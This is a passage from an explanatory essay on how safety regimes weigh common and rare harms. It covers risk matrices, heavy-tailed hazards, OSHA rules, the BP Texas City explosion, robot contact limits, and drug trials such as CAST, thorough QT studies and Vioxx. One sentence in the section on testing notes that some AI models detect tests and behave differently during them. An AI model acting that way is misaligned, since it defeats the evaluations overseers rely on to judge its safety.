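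| Hazard | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 loss, once a year | 5 | 1 | 5 | $10,000 |
| $10 billion loss, yearly probability 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | $1 million |
| $10 trillion loss, yearly probability 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | $1 billion |

The $10,000 and $10 billion losses tie because the scores only rank hazards, but multiplying them treats a 5 as five times a 1. Here the larger loss is a million times the smaller one. The $10 trillion loss ties with them because the scale stops at 5, however bad the loss is.

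A well-designed matrix can reduce the problem of unequal steps. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), each likelihood band is about five times the one below, and the impact scale is also logarithmic. But the register's example for the top impact score, 5, is more than 1,000 deaths, so on that measure an event that killed 1,001 people would score the same as one that killed 500,000.

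The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic and a failure of the water supply in the same cell of its risk matrix, with likelihood 4 and impact 5. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The water failure's impact score rose to 5 because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. Both risks may deserve urgent attention, but planners can't compare their expected deaths from the shared cell alone and need the descriptions behind the scores.

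Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that several of these faults come from the mathematics of the grid. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Their categories don't provide enough information to decide where to spend money, and two people may rate the same hazard in opposite ways because rating likelihood and severity requires judgement.

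Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance when the more severe hazards are rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this with a grid of four cells. Both scales run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and the example assumes that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035. Under this assumption, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low.

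Risk matrices do not always underrate severe harms. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which the matrix overrates the larger and rarer of two fuel leaks.

Another of Cox's results does give rare catastrophes a low priority. Many matrices use red for the highest priority and green for the lowest, and Cox sets three conditions for the colours that together make the whole of the lowest likelihood band green, however severe the hazard. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the proof. The first condition is that every red hazard should carry more risk than every green one, since otherwise the colours would mean nothing. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains hazards with almost no risk and cannot be red. The other two conditions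 are that a small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green straight into red, and that equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible.

The proof assumes that severity has a maximum. Without one, the cell for the rarest and most severe hazards would contain both negligible and enormous risks, so neither red nor green would be right for it. A committee that wants to prioritize such hazards has to do so outside the matrix.

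It is less clear how often these errors matter in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, as the theory requires, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix misranked hazards only after the researchers added invented data points that followed the pattern of the real ones. They advise people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. A matrix can at least include a severe hazard that nobody has a test for.

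### Heavy tails

Past accidents can also mislead when the size of a harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total harm. Pandemics and wars are standard examples. In the invented hazard below, events ten times larger are only five times rarer.

| Deaths per event | Average gap between events | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
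| 1 | 1 year | 1 |
| 10 | 5 years | 2 |
| 100 | 25 years | 4 |
| 1,000 | 125 years | 8 |
| 10,000 | 625 years | 16 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 years | 32 |

The true average is 63 deaths a year, and more than half of it comes from an event that happens about once in 3,000 years. A committee with 25 years of records has a 78% chance of seeing none of the three largest kinds of event. Its records would then show about 7 deaths a year, a ninth of the true average, and it would rank this hazard below one that reliably kills 20 people a year. If an event with 10,000 deaths did fall within the 25 years, the records would show more than 400 deaths a year, far above the true average. These errors would cancel out over many such records, but the committee can't average them out because it has only one.

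The same shortage of data makes a heavy tail hard to prove. If events ten times larger were a hundred times rarer, the true average would be only 1.1 deaths a year, and the average from 25 years of records would usually be close to it. Telling the two patterns apart depends on a few of the largest events, so someone who wants a standard to cover a catastrophe cannot simply assume the worse one.

Planners may also exclude extreme outcomes on purpose. The UK government scores each risk using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes so that preparations stay proportionate. That makes sense for stocking warehouses, but for a hazard like the one in the table, it could leave most of the expected deaths out of the score.

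### When use differs from the trial

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a company's 30,000 test trips consist of 3,000 different journeys, each driven ten times with little variation. The company has only about 3,000 independent trials, so it can rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, but not rates as low as 1 in 10,000.

Results from even a varied test may not hold in a new setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference between settings well enough to correct for it. Some AI models can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

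Updates cause a similar problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair to a safety-critical system except to run the software for a long time without a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews more recent methods, which let a company use some of the evidence from the old version if it has grounds to believe that the new one is at least as safe. Without such grounds, a company that updates its software every month never has more than a month of evidence about the version on the road.

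## What happened in workplace, machinery and chemical plant safety?

When the US Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it ordered the agency to turn existing standards into law so that there would be rules to enforce almost at once. Most were consensus standards, which industry committees had written for companies to follow voluntarily. OSHA could leave a standard out only if it found that the standard would not improve safety or health. The agency issued most of the standards in May 1971, in *National Consensus Standards and Established Federal Standards*, without the usual public consultation.

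### Ice, ladders and grinding wheels

Harter's *In Search of OSHA* (1977) traced many of the agency's odd rules to two hasty edits. Harter was a government lawyer who had helped lead a presidential task force on OSHA. The agency's editors changed "should" to "shall", which turned recommendations into legal duties, and they often cut the words that limited a rule to particular circumstances. One committee had wanted to stop workers who cut ice from ponds from putting it in their drinks, because it could be contaminated. Without that context, the rule banned all employees from putting ice in drinking water. The ladder rules filled 22 pages of fine print and included the Latin names of acceptable woods, because they had begun as a specification for ladder makers.

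In 1978, OSHA revoked 928 provisions that were unneeded or unrelated to safety, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*. They made up about a tenth of the standards' words. A notice from OSHA (1984) dealt with provisions that inspectors could not enforce because they still said "should".

The famous examples are weaker evidence for the critics than they look. About nine-tenths of the text survived the 1978 revocation, and the Latin names of woods have no bearing on any hazard, so they don't show that standards favor minor hazards that are easy to measure.

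Grinding wheels are a better test of whether standards favor hazards that are easy to measure. One rule required a gap of one-eighth of an inch between the wheel and the rest that supports the work, and inspectors issued 6,400 citations under it in a single year. No rule limited the wheel's speed, which is about as easy to measure and which Harter called critical to its safety. The detailed rules on machine guards also covered only seven types of machine, which safety engineers put at no more than 15% of the types in use. Printing presses and conveyors fell under a general clause that gave employers little idea of what to do. Measurability cannot explain these omissions. OSHA had inherited whatever rules the committees had happened to write.

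### Injuries and slow diseases

The imbalance between injuries and diseases fits the critics' complaint better. The 1971 package listed about 400 toxic substances, but few of its other general industry standards dealt with health. By 2015, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015), OSHA had issued only 36 health standards. It regulated 470 substances, mostly with outdated exposure limits, and set no limits for many others. The agency could in theory use the employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace, but it rarely did so for health hazards because it considered the burden of proof too high.

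In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that an agency under pressure to produce rules will tend to write them about hazards like missing railings. If a worker falls from a platform that has no railing, the cause and the injury are both obvious, and the cost of a railing is easy to estimate. It is much harder to say what an employer should have done about a cancer that develops fifteen years after a worker started at a chemical plant, and people will dispute what caused it.

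Harter's simpler explanation was that industry had no voluntary health standards for OSHA to take over. This doesn't explain why the industry committees hadn't written any. They may have avoided writing standards for diseases for Wilson's reason, or because exposure controls are expensive.

Later events suggest that traceability was only part of the explanation. In 1977 Eula Bingham, a scientist who had worked on the causes of cancer, took over OSHA and promised to pursue "whales" instead of "minnows". The U.S. Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981* records new standards for cotton dust, lead, benzene and three other industrial chemicals in her first two years. Then inflation rose, President Carter began a campaign to cut the cost of regulation, and OSHA issued only one more health standard during her term. The agency's priorities and the politics of cost changed during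 this period, but diseases remained as hard to trace as before.

In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit because the agency had not first shown that exposure under the old limit posed a significant risk. OSHA seldom needs that kind of study to justify requiring a railing.

OSHA's record supports the claim that hazards with visible causes get more detailed rules. It is poor evidence that measurability predicts coverage better than severity does, because many of the injuries from those hazards were severe too. The National Safety Council estimated in 1970 that more than 14,000 workers a year died on the job. The record also doesn't clearly show that the easy rules drew effort away from worse hazards. Harter thought OSHA used up its early energy on a code it then had to tear down and rebuild, but that happened because it rushed to adopt old standards, and a rushed set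 of health rules might have taken just as much effort.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. At one point the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control screen showed 7.9 feet. Liquid overflowed into the pipework, the pressure relief valves opened, and the liquid reached a 1950s drum and vent stack that had no flare to burn off vapour. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

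These details come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. Both inquiries distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions.

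BP judged both kinds of safety mainly by injury rates. Its main measure was recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, which counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" rate to a senior executive. Three people died there that year, and BP still raised the site's bonuses.

Other figures were getting worse. The Baker Panel's *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) found that the number of times hazardous material escaped from pipes and vessels at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. People at the refinery knew about the danger. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably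 be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

The bonus scheme at BP's Texas City refinery is the closest thing to a test of displacement. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on whether staff completed process safety tasks, such as repairs called for in an audit. BP then dropped this measure. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result when an employer stops rewarding one task and keeps rewarding another. However, the evidence comes from one refinery, with no similar site for comparison.

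OSHA, the regulator, also relied on injury rates. It targeted many of its inspections at workplaces where those rates were high, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this had reduced attention to rare catastrophes. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious class at the refinery and fined BP $21 million.

Since 1992 OSHA had already required companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, maintain critical equipment and review changes, but the rule left much to the company's judgement. The Baker Panel's consultants found that all five refineries met its requirements for analysing where to put buildings, yet each still had permanent buildings that stood in hazard zones and would not protect the people inside from an explosion. At Texas City, staff had ticked off the analysis for the trailers without any significant study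 of the blast hazard.

Money is the main rival explanation. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and listed budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2005, although the refinery's manager got part of the second cut reversed. The Baker Panel said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funding from safety projects to save money. Replacing the old drum with a flare would have cost far more than a seat belt campaign, so BP might have preferred the campaign even if it had measured both hazards equally well.

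BP could have measured much of the explosion hazard. It already counted releases of hazardous material. In the five years before the Texas City disaster, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and the computer had stored the readings. The injury rate had advantages besides being measurable. The law required companies to record injuries, refineries could compare their rates, and BP paid people for low ones. Texas City is therefore strong evidence that rewarding people for one number can draw attention away from a worse hazard, but only partial evidence that the worse hazard was hard to measure.

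### The accident pyramid

A low injury rate reassured BP's managers partly because of a theory from 1931. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. The figures form a pyramid when drawn as a diagram, and many safety managers took this to mean that preventing accidents at the base would reduce those at the top in proportion.

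Manuele (2011) called the belief that preventing minor accidents also prevents severe ones a myth that safety professionals should give up. Marriott, in *Triangular Fallacy*, argued that minor and major accidents have few causal links, if any, and that work on minor accidents takes attention away from high-risk events. A consultancy's study, reported by The Safety Mag, also found that the underlying causes of serious injuries, such as missing controls and badly designed equipment, tend to differ from those of minor ones.

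An invented plant shows how the pyramid can mislead even if its ratios are right on average:

| Cause | Minor injuries per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, cuts and falls | 98 | 0.01 |
| Leaks and fires | 2 | 0.10 |

If the plant halves its slips, cuts and falls, and the deaths they cause, minor injuries drop by 49% but expected deaths drop by less than 5%, from 0.11 to 0.105. If it halves leaks and fires instead, expected deaths drop by 45% but minor injuries drop by only 1%, so a manager who watches the injury rate will hardly notice the improvement.

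Records from US mines give the theory some support. Less serious incidents at a mine can help to predict deaths there in the following year, though with significant exceptions. This is plausible where the same hazard, such as a moving vehicle, causes both bruises and deaths. In a refinery, the causes of a twisted ankle have much less in common with those of a vapour cloud. As the Baker Panel noted, explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the injury figures.

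### Counting leaks instead

Both inquiries recommended separate indicators for process safety. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had already recommended in its guide HSG254 (2006) that companies choose two kinds of indicator for each important safeguard, a pairing it calls "dual assurance". A leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work that keeps the safeguard effective, and a lagging indicator shows when it has failed. For the tower at Texas City, the leading indicator could have been the share of level alarms tested on time, and the lagging indicator the number of start-ups in which the liquid level went out of range. Britain had also already required offshore operators to argue for the safety of a whole installation since the Piper Alpha disaster.

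In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute published its recommended practice API RP 754 in 2010. It has four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the most serious escapes of material, for instance those that cause a death or exceed a set quantity within an hour.
- Tier 2 counts smaller escapes.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve opening.
- Tier 4 covers everyday discipline, such as overdue inspections.

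Companies report the upper two tiers publicly and use the lower two mostly inside the plant. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, designed its own matching set. One aim of CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* is to let companies compare themselves with each other, which had been one attraction of the injury rate.

These indicators measure something closer to the severe harm, but the BP data show that they can still mislead. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while escapes of material rose by 52%. A manager could have used the first figure to report progress and the second to raise the alarm. The counts were also hard to compare, because some refineries counted a whole piping system as one overdue inspection and others counted each point where a thickness measurement was overdue. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost nothing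 overdue, but the panel's consultants found overdue vessels and numerous overdue piping inspections there.

Whether the indicators have prevented disasters is much less certain. A fall in Tier 1 events would be encouraging, but it could also come from better luck, less work or less honest reporting. Disasters are too rare for their numbers to show whether the indicators work. If refineries had averaged two disasters a decade before the indicators, they would have a 41% chance of one or none in the next decade even with no improvement.

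In at least one case since 2005, a published warning did not prevent a fatal accident. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99 escapes of material in 2005, more than five times as many as the next highest of the four refineries outside Texas City. The Baker Panel published that figure more than fifteen years before a release of naphtha at Toledo caught fire in 2022 and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the Toledo accident with Texas City. Indicators help only if someone with a budget acts on them. However, a single accident so much later cannot show how many others the indicators prevented.

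### Robots that may touch people

Industrial robots usually work behind fences because their arms are powerful enough to kill a person. When manufacturers began to sell lighter arms for work alongside people, a standards committee had to decide how hard these arms could touch someone. It published the limits in a Technical Specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016).

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The committee set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the readings. If that term has its usual meaning, about three-quarters of the volunteers had started to feel pain at or below the limit, so contact within the limit can still hurt. The force limits come instead from a review of 188 publications and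 are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise.

The limits below apply when the robot traps part of the body. A force of 10 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

| Part of the body | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) | Limits for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 | None given |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 65 | None given |
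| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | Twice as high |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 | 140 | Twice as high |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 220 | Twice as high |

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body as a spring of stiffness *k*, and the highest safe speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

where *F* is the force limit for a brief impact and *μ* combines the mass of the robot with that of the body part. If the two masses are *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ, then *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). Take a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg. For the chest, the specification assumes 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, so *μ* is 10.9 kg and the robot may move at 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second. A hand weighs only 0.6 kg and can recoil, so although it is stiffer, at 75,000 N/m, the same robot may strike it at about 1.35 metres per second. The pressure limit can require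 a lower speed if the contact area is small.

Pain is a fairly good proxy for serious injury here. Researchers cannot ethically break volunteers' ribs to measure the force required, but they can apply pressure and stop when it starts to hurt. When a blunt object presses against the chest, pain begins well before a rib breaks, so a limit near the pain threshold also protects against fractures. According to the specification, the pressure values come from a single study and later research may change them.

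The proxy doesn't work for the head or for sharp tools, and the committee treated both differently. It gave no allowance for a brief impact on the skull or face, and required designers to prevent contact with the head, eyes, ears and throat wherever reasonably practicable. A blunt probe can't measure how easily a knife cuts skin, so the company that installs the robot must consider the tool and the workpiece in its risk assessment, and round off, cover or fence in anything dangerous.

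Force limits are also not the only way to let people near a robot. The arm can stop before a person enters its area, or it can slow and then stop as scanners detect someone approaching. These methods suit powerful robots that would hit a person too hard to meet any acceptable pain threshold. Both methods depend on sensors and circuits working when needed, so the robot standards draw on functional safety standards to set reliability requirements for them.

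The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main robot safety standard, incorporated the specification's contact limits and other requirements for collaborative work. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and deadly with a blade. A buyer can no longer ensure safety just by choosing the right model of arm.

The committee's numerical limits support the claim that measurable hazards get more specific rules. But its rules become stricter where the harm could be worse, and for the worst harms it chose separation and guarding over a permitted dose. The committee chose its method based on severity and could set numbers only where the hazard was measurable. Counting only the numerical limits would therefore wrongly suggest that it cared more about bruises than about crushed skulls.

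Installers may spend their time with a pressure gauge and fill in the rest of the risk assessment as carelessly as Texas City's staff did for the trailers. Researchers can't tell from the standards whether this happens. They would need to compare how installers spent their working hours, and the injuries at their sites, before and after the contact limits appeared.

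## What does drug regulation show about common and rare harms?

The US Congress passed the drug acts of 1938 and 1962 because drugs had killed or maimed people, which counts against the idea that regulators begin with whatever is easy to measure. But the trials companies now run to show that a drug is safe detect common harms far better than rare ones.

### Two disasters and two laws

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The firm's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and that the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died,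 many of them children with sore throats.

Selling a poisonous medicine was legal at the time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have brought a charge. FDA's commissioner called the charge "technical and trivial", but the agency used it to recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

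A few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, so measurability does not explain this gap in the law. Congress had never required anyone to check. A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's own history. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill's drug provisions and passed it, and from 1938 companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

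The next disaster happened mostly outside the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, distrusted the safety data in the American application and kept asking for more, according to Global Health Now. The company withdrew the application after the birth defects became known in late 1961, but about 20,000 Americans had already received the drug in a loosely run trial.

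Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Their best-known provision requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The disaster explains the timing of the amendments better than their content. The amendments also required companies to report harms that emerged after approval, which was much closer to the problem.

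### What 1,500 patients can reveal

Regulators still had to decide how many people should take a drug before approval. The United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on numbers through ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines. ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. These trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

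The rarer the harm, the more likely it is that none of the 1,500 will suffer it.

| How often the drug causes the harm | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 10 |

If a drug gives 1 user in 100 a headache and destroys the liver of 1 in 10,000, the trials will measure the headaches fairly well and probably miss the liver failures. This can happen even if everyone considers liver failure more important. Even if one liver failure did occur in a trial, the company could reasonably say that it might have another cause.

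Slow harms are even harder to find. If none of the 100 patients who take the drug for a year has a serious reaction, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3%, and ICH gives the same figure. A harm that starts in the second year would not show up, however common it was. ICH accepted this partly because most side effects seem to begin within the first few months, though it admitted the evidence was incomplete.

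The guideline does call for more patients in some circumstances, such as a warning from animal studies or similar drugs, a need to know the rate of a specific serious harm, or a small or uncertain benefit. A severe harm therefore gets extra testing if someone already suspects it.

The patients in trials also differ from those who later take the drug. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* notes that developers usually exclude pregnant women and that older people are often badly under-represented. It also cites a count of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) were later withdrawn or given a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a safety communication, typically about four years after approval. The trials had therefore left much to learn about the drugs' safety, although the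 71 drugs were not necessarily all dangerous, since a safety communication can concern a problem that doctors can manage.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

A trial can also mislead because of what it measures. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as a laboratory value, that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Trials that use surrogates need less time and fewer patients, but their results are useful only if changes in the surrogate reliably go with changes in the outcome.

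In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. By then, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease.

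The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed that patient's extra beats, so everyone the trial compared had already improved on the surrogate.

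The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
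| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, so this severe harm was not rare. It had been hard to see because heart attack survivors often die of heart problems anyway, so a doctor who lost a patient could reasonably blame the disease. Detecting the difference required a placebo group of several hundred people.

Milder events, namely fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups. A safety monitor who counted only these would have called the drugs harmless, much as BP's managers were reassured by a low injury rate.

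The trial continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. Its researchers sought patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). CAST-II also ended early, after more deaths on the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Some surrogates are more reliable. Lowering blood pressure, for example, generally prevents strokes.

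### A measurable signal for a rare rhythm

Some drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart can disturb its rhythm. The QT interval is the time on a heart tracing from the start of the electrical signal that makes the lower chambers contract to the end of their recovery. A drug that lengthens this interval too much can cause torsade de pointes, a rare abnormal rhythm that may stop without treatment or may kill. At least four drugs left the market for this reason between 1997 and 2001, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. They included terfenadine, for hay fever, and cisapride, for heartburn.

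Few companies could run a trial large enough to count such a rare event. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), usually called E14, asks them to measure the QT interval instead. In a "thorough QT study", healthy volunteers take the new drug, often at well above the normal dose. Researchers compare it with a placebo and with a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. Including the second drug shows whether the study could have detected a small effect.

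Drugs that lengthen the average QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade de pointes. A study is negative if the 95% upper confidence limit for the drug's effect on the interval is below 10 milliseconds at every time point.

Suppose 50 volunteers take a drug and the change in their QT intervals has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The standard error of the average is 10/√50, or 1.4, so the upper limit is 1.645 × 1.4, or 2.3, above the average. An average change of 4 milliseconds gives an upper limit of 6.3, and the drug passes. An average change of 8 gives 10.3, and the study is positive. If the drug caused torsade in 1 user in 10,000, a trial that counted cases would need about 30,000 people, by the rule of three. The QT study needs far fewer people because every volunteer supplies a measurement.

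In *FDA's insights*, agency staff Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025) examined 424 QT study reports that FDA had reviewed since 2016. Of these, 70 involved drugs that lengthened the interval. After a positive result, later trials usually include closer heart monitoring, and FDA may still approve the drug with a warning or a lower maximum dose.

According to Ji and colleagues, no drug has left the US market because of torsade since the FDA adopted these guidelines. That is an impressive change from the withdrawals of the 1990s, but E14 is not the only reason for it. European regulators had issued similar advice in 1997, and companies had learned to screen out molecules that block hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval most often do so by blocking this channel.

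The screening also stopped drugs that might have been safe. One large company found a QT effect in 11 new compounds during the 18 months to November 1999, dropped eight of them and slowed work on the other three. *Drug-induced Proarrhythmia and Torsade de Pointes* also reports that companies abandoned potentially useful medicines because of isolated results. Nobody knows how many were harmless, because the companies never finished testing them.

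Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, is one well-understood false alarm. It blocks hERG but carries little risk of torsade. *Integrating drug effects on individual cardiac ionic currents and cardiac action potentials* explains that verapamil also reduces the flow of calcium into heart cells, which offsets much of the effect of blocking hERG. A company that had discovered verapamil in 2000 and tested only hERG might well have abandoned it.

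Regulators have since made the test cheaper and somewhat less crude. The original analysis looked at each time point separately and judged the drug on the largest average effect, which random variation tends to exaggerate. Since 2015 ICH has accepted an analysis that uses all the measurements together to relate the drug's concentration in the blood to the change in QT. Among the studies that Ji and colleagues examined, those using this method had a median size 35% to 67% smaller, depending on the design. Companies can also use data from early trials they would have run anyway. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023.

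In its questions and answers on the guideline, ICH (2022) also allowed companies to support a small human study with laboratory and animal evidence. The human study of nirmatrelvir, a component of the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid, had only ten volunteers, and the drug levels in their blood did not reach the multiple FDA normally wants. The agency accepted the study because the drug had very little effect on hERG and did not lengthen the interval in monkeys. Since 2013 an international project has also been developing tests that cover several heart channels, which should produce fewer false alarms like the one for verapamil.

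E14 therefore dealt with a rare and severe harm through a measurable sign that nearly always comes before it. The opposite complaint, that attention to QT could lead developers to overlook other significant toxicities, may now be more serious. Ji and colleagues report this concern among scientists but don't measure how companies divide their effort, so it is plausible but unproven.

### Vioxx

Applied Clinical Trials points out that the painkiller Vioxx damaged the heart in a way that QT testing is not designed to detect. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. Its main attraction was that it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, but it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

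The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Around 0.4% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, the manufacturer of Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not show whether this was right because it had no placebo group. ICH had noted in its 1995 guideline that comparing a drug with another active drug does not show how often an event would happen without either.

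In 2004, a placebo-controlled trial that Merck had designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel established that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Of the 1,287 people on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The difference became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

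In that trial, there were about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took Vioxx for a year, well above the 1 in 1,000 that ICH treats as rare. But among the 100 patients ICH wants to see treated for a year, that is less than one extra event, in a group where about one might have had a heart attack or stroke anyway. Like the CAST drugs, Vioxx was dangerous because it caused more of something that was already common.

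### Reports from doctors

The oldest way to find harms after approval is to collect reports from doctors, patients and companies. It works best when the harm is rare and distinctive. If a drug harms 100 of its million users and doctors report 10% to 20% of cases, the regulator receives 10 to 20 reports. That is enough to raise suspicion when the condition is as unusual as torsade.

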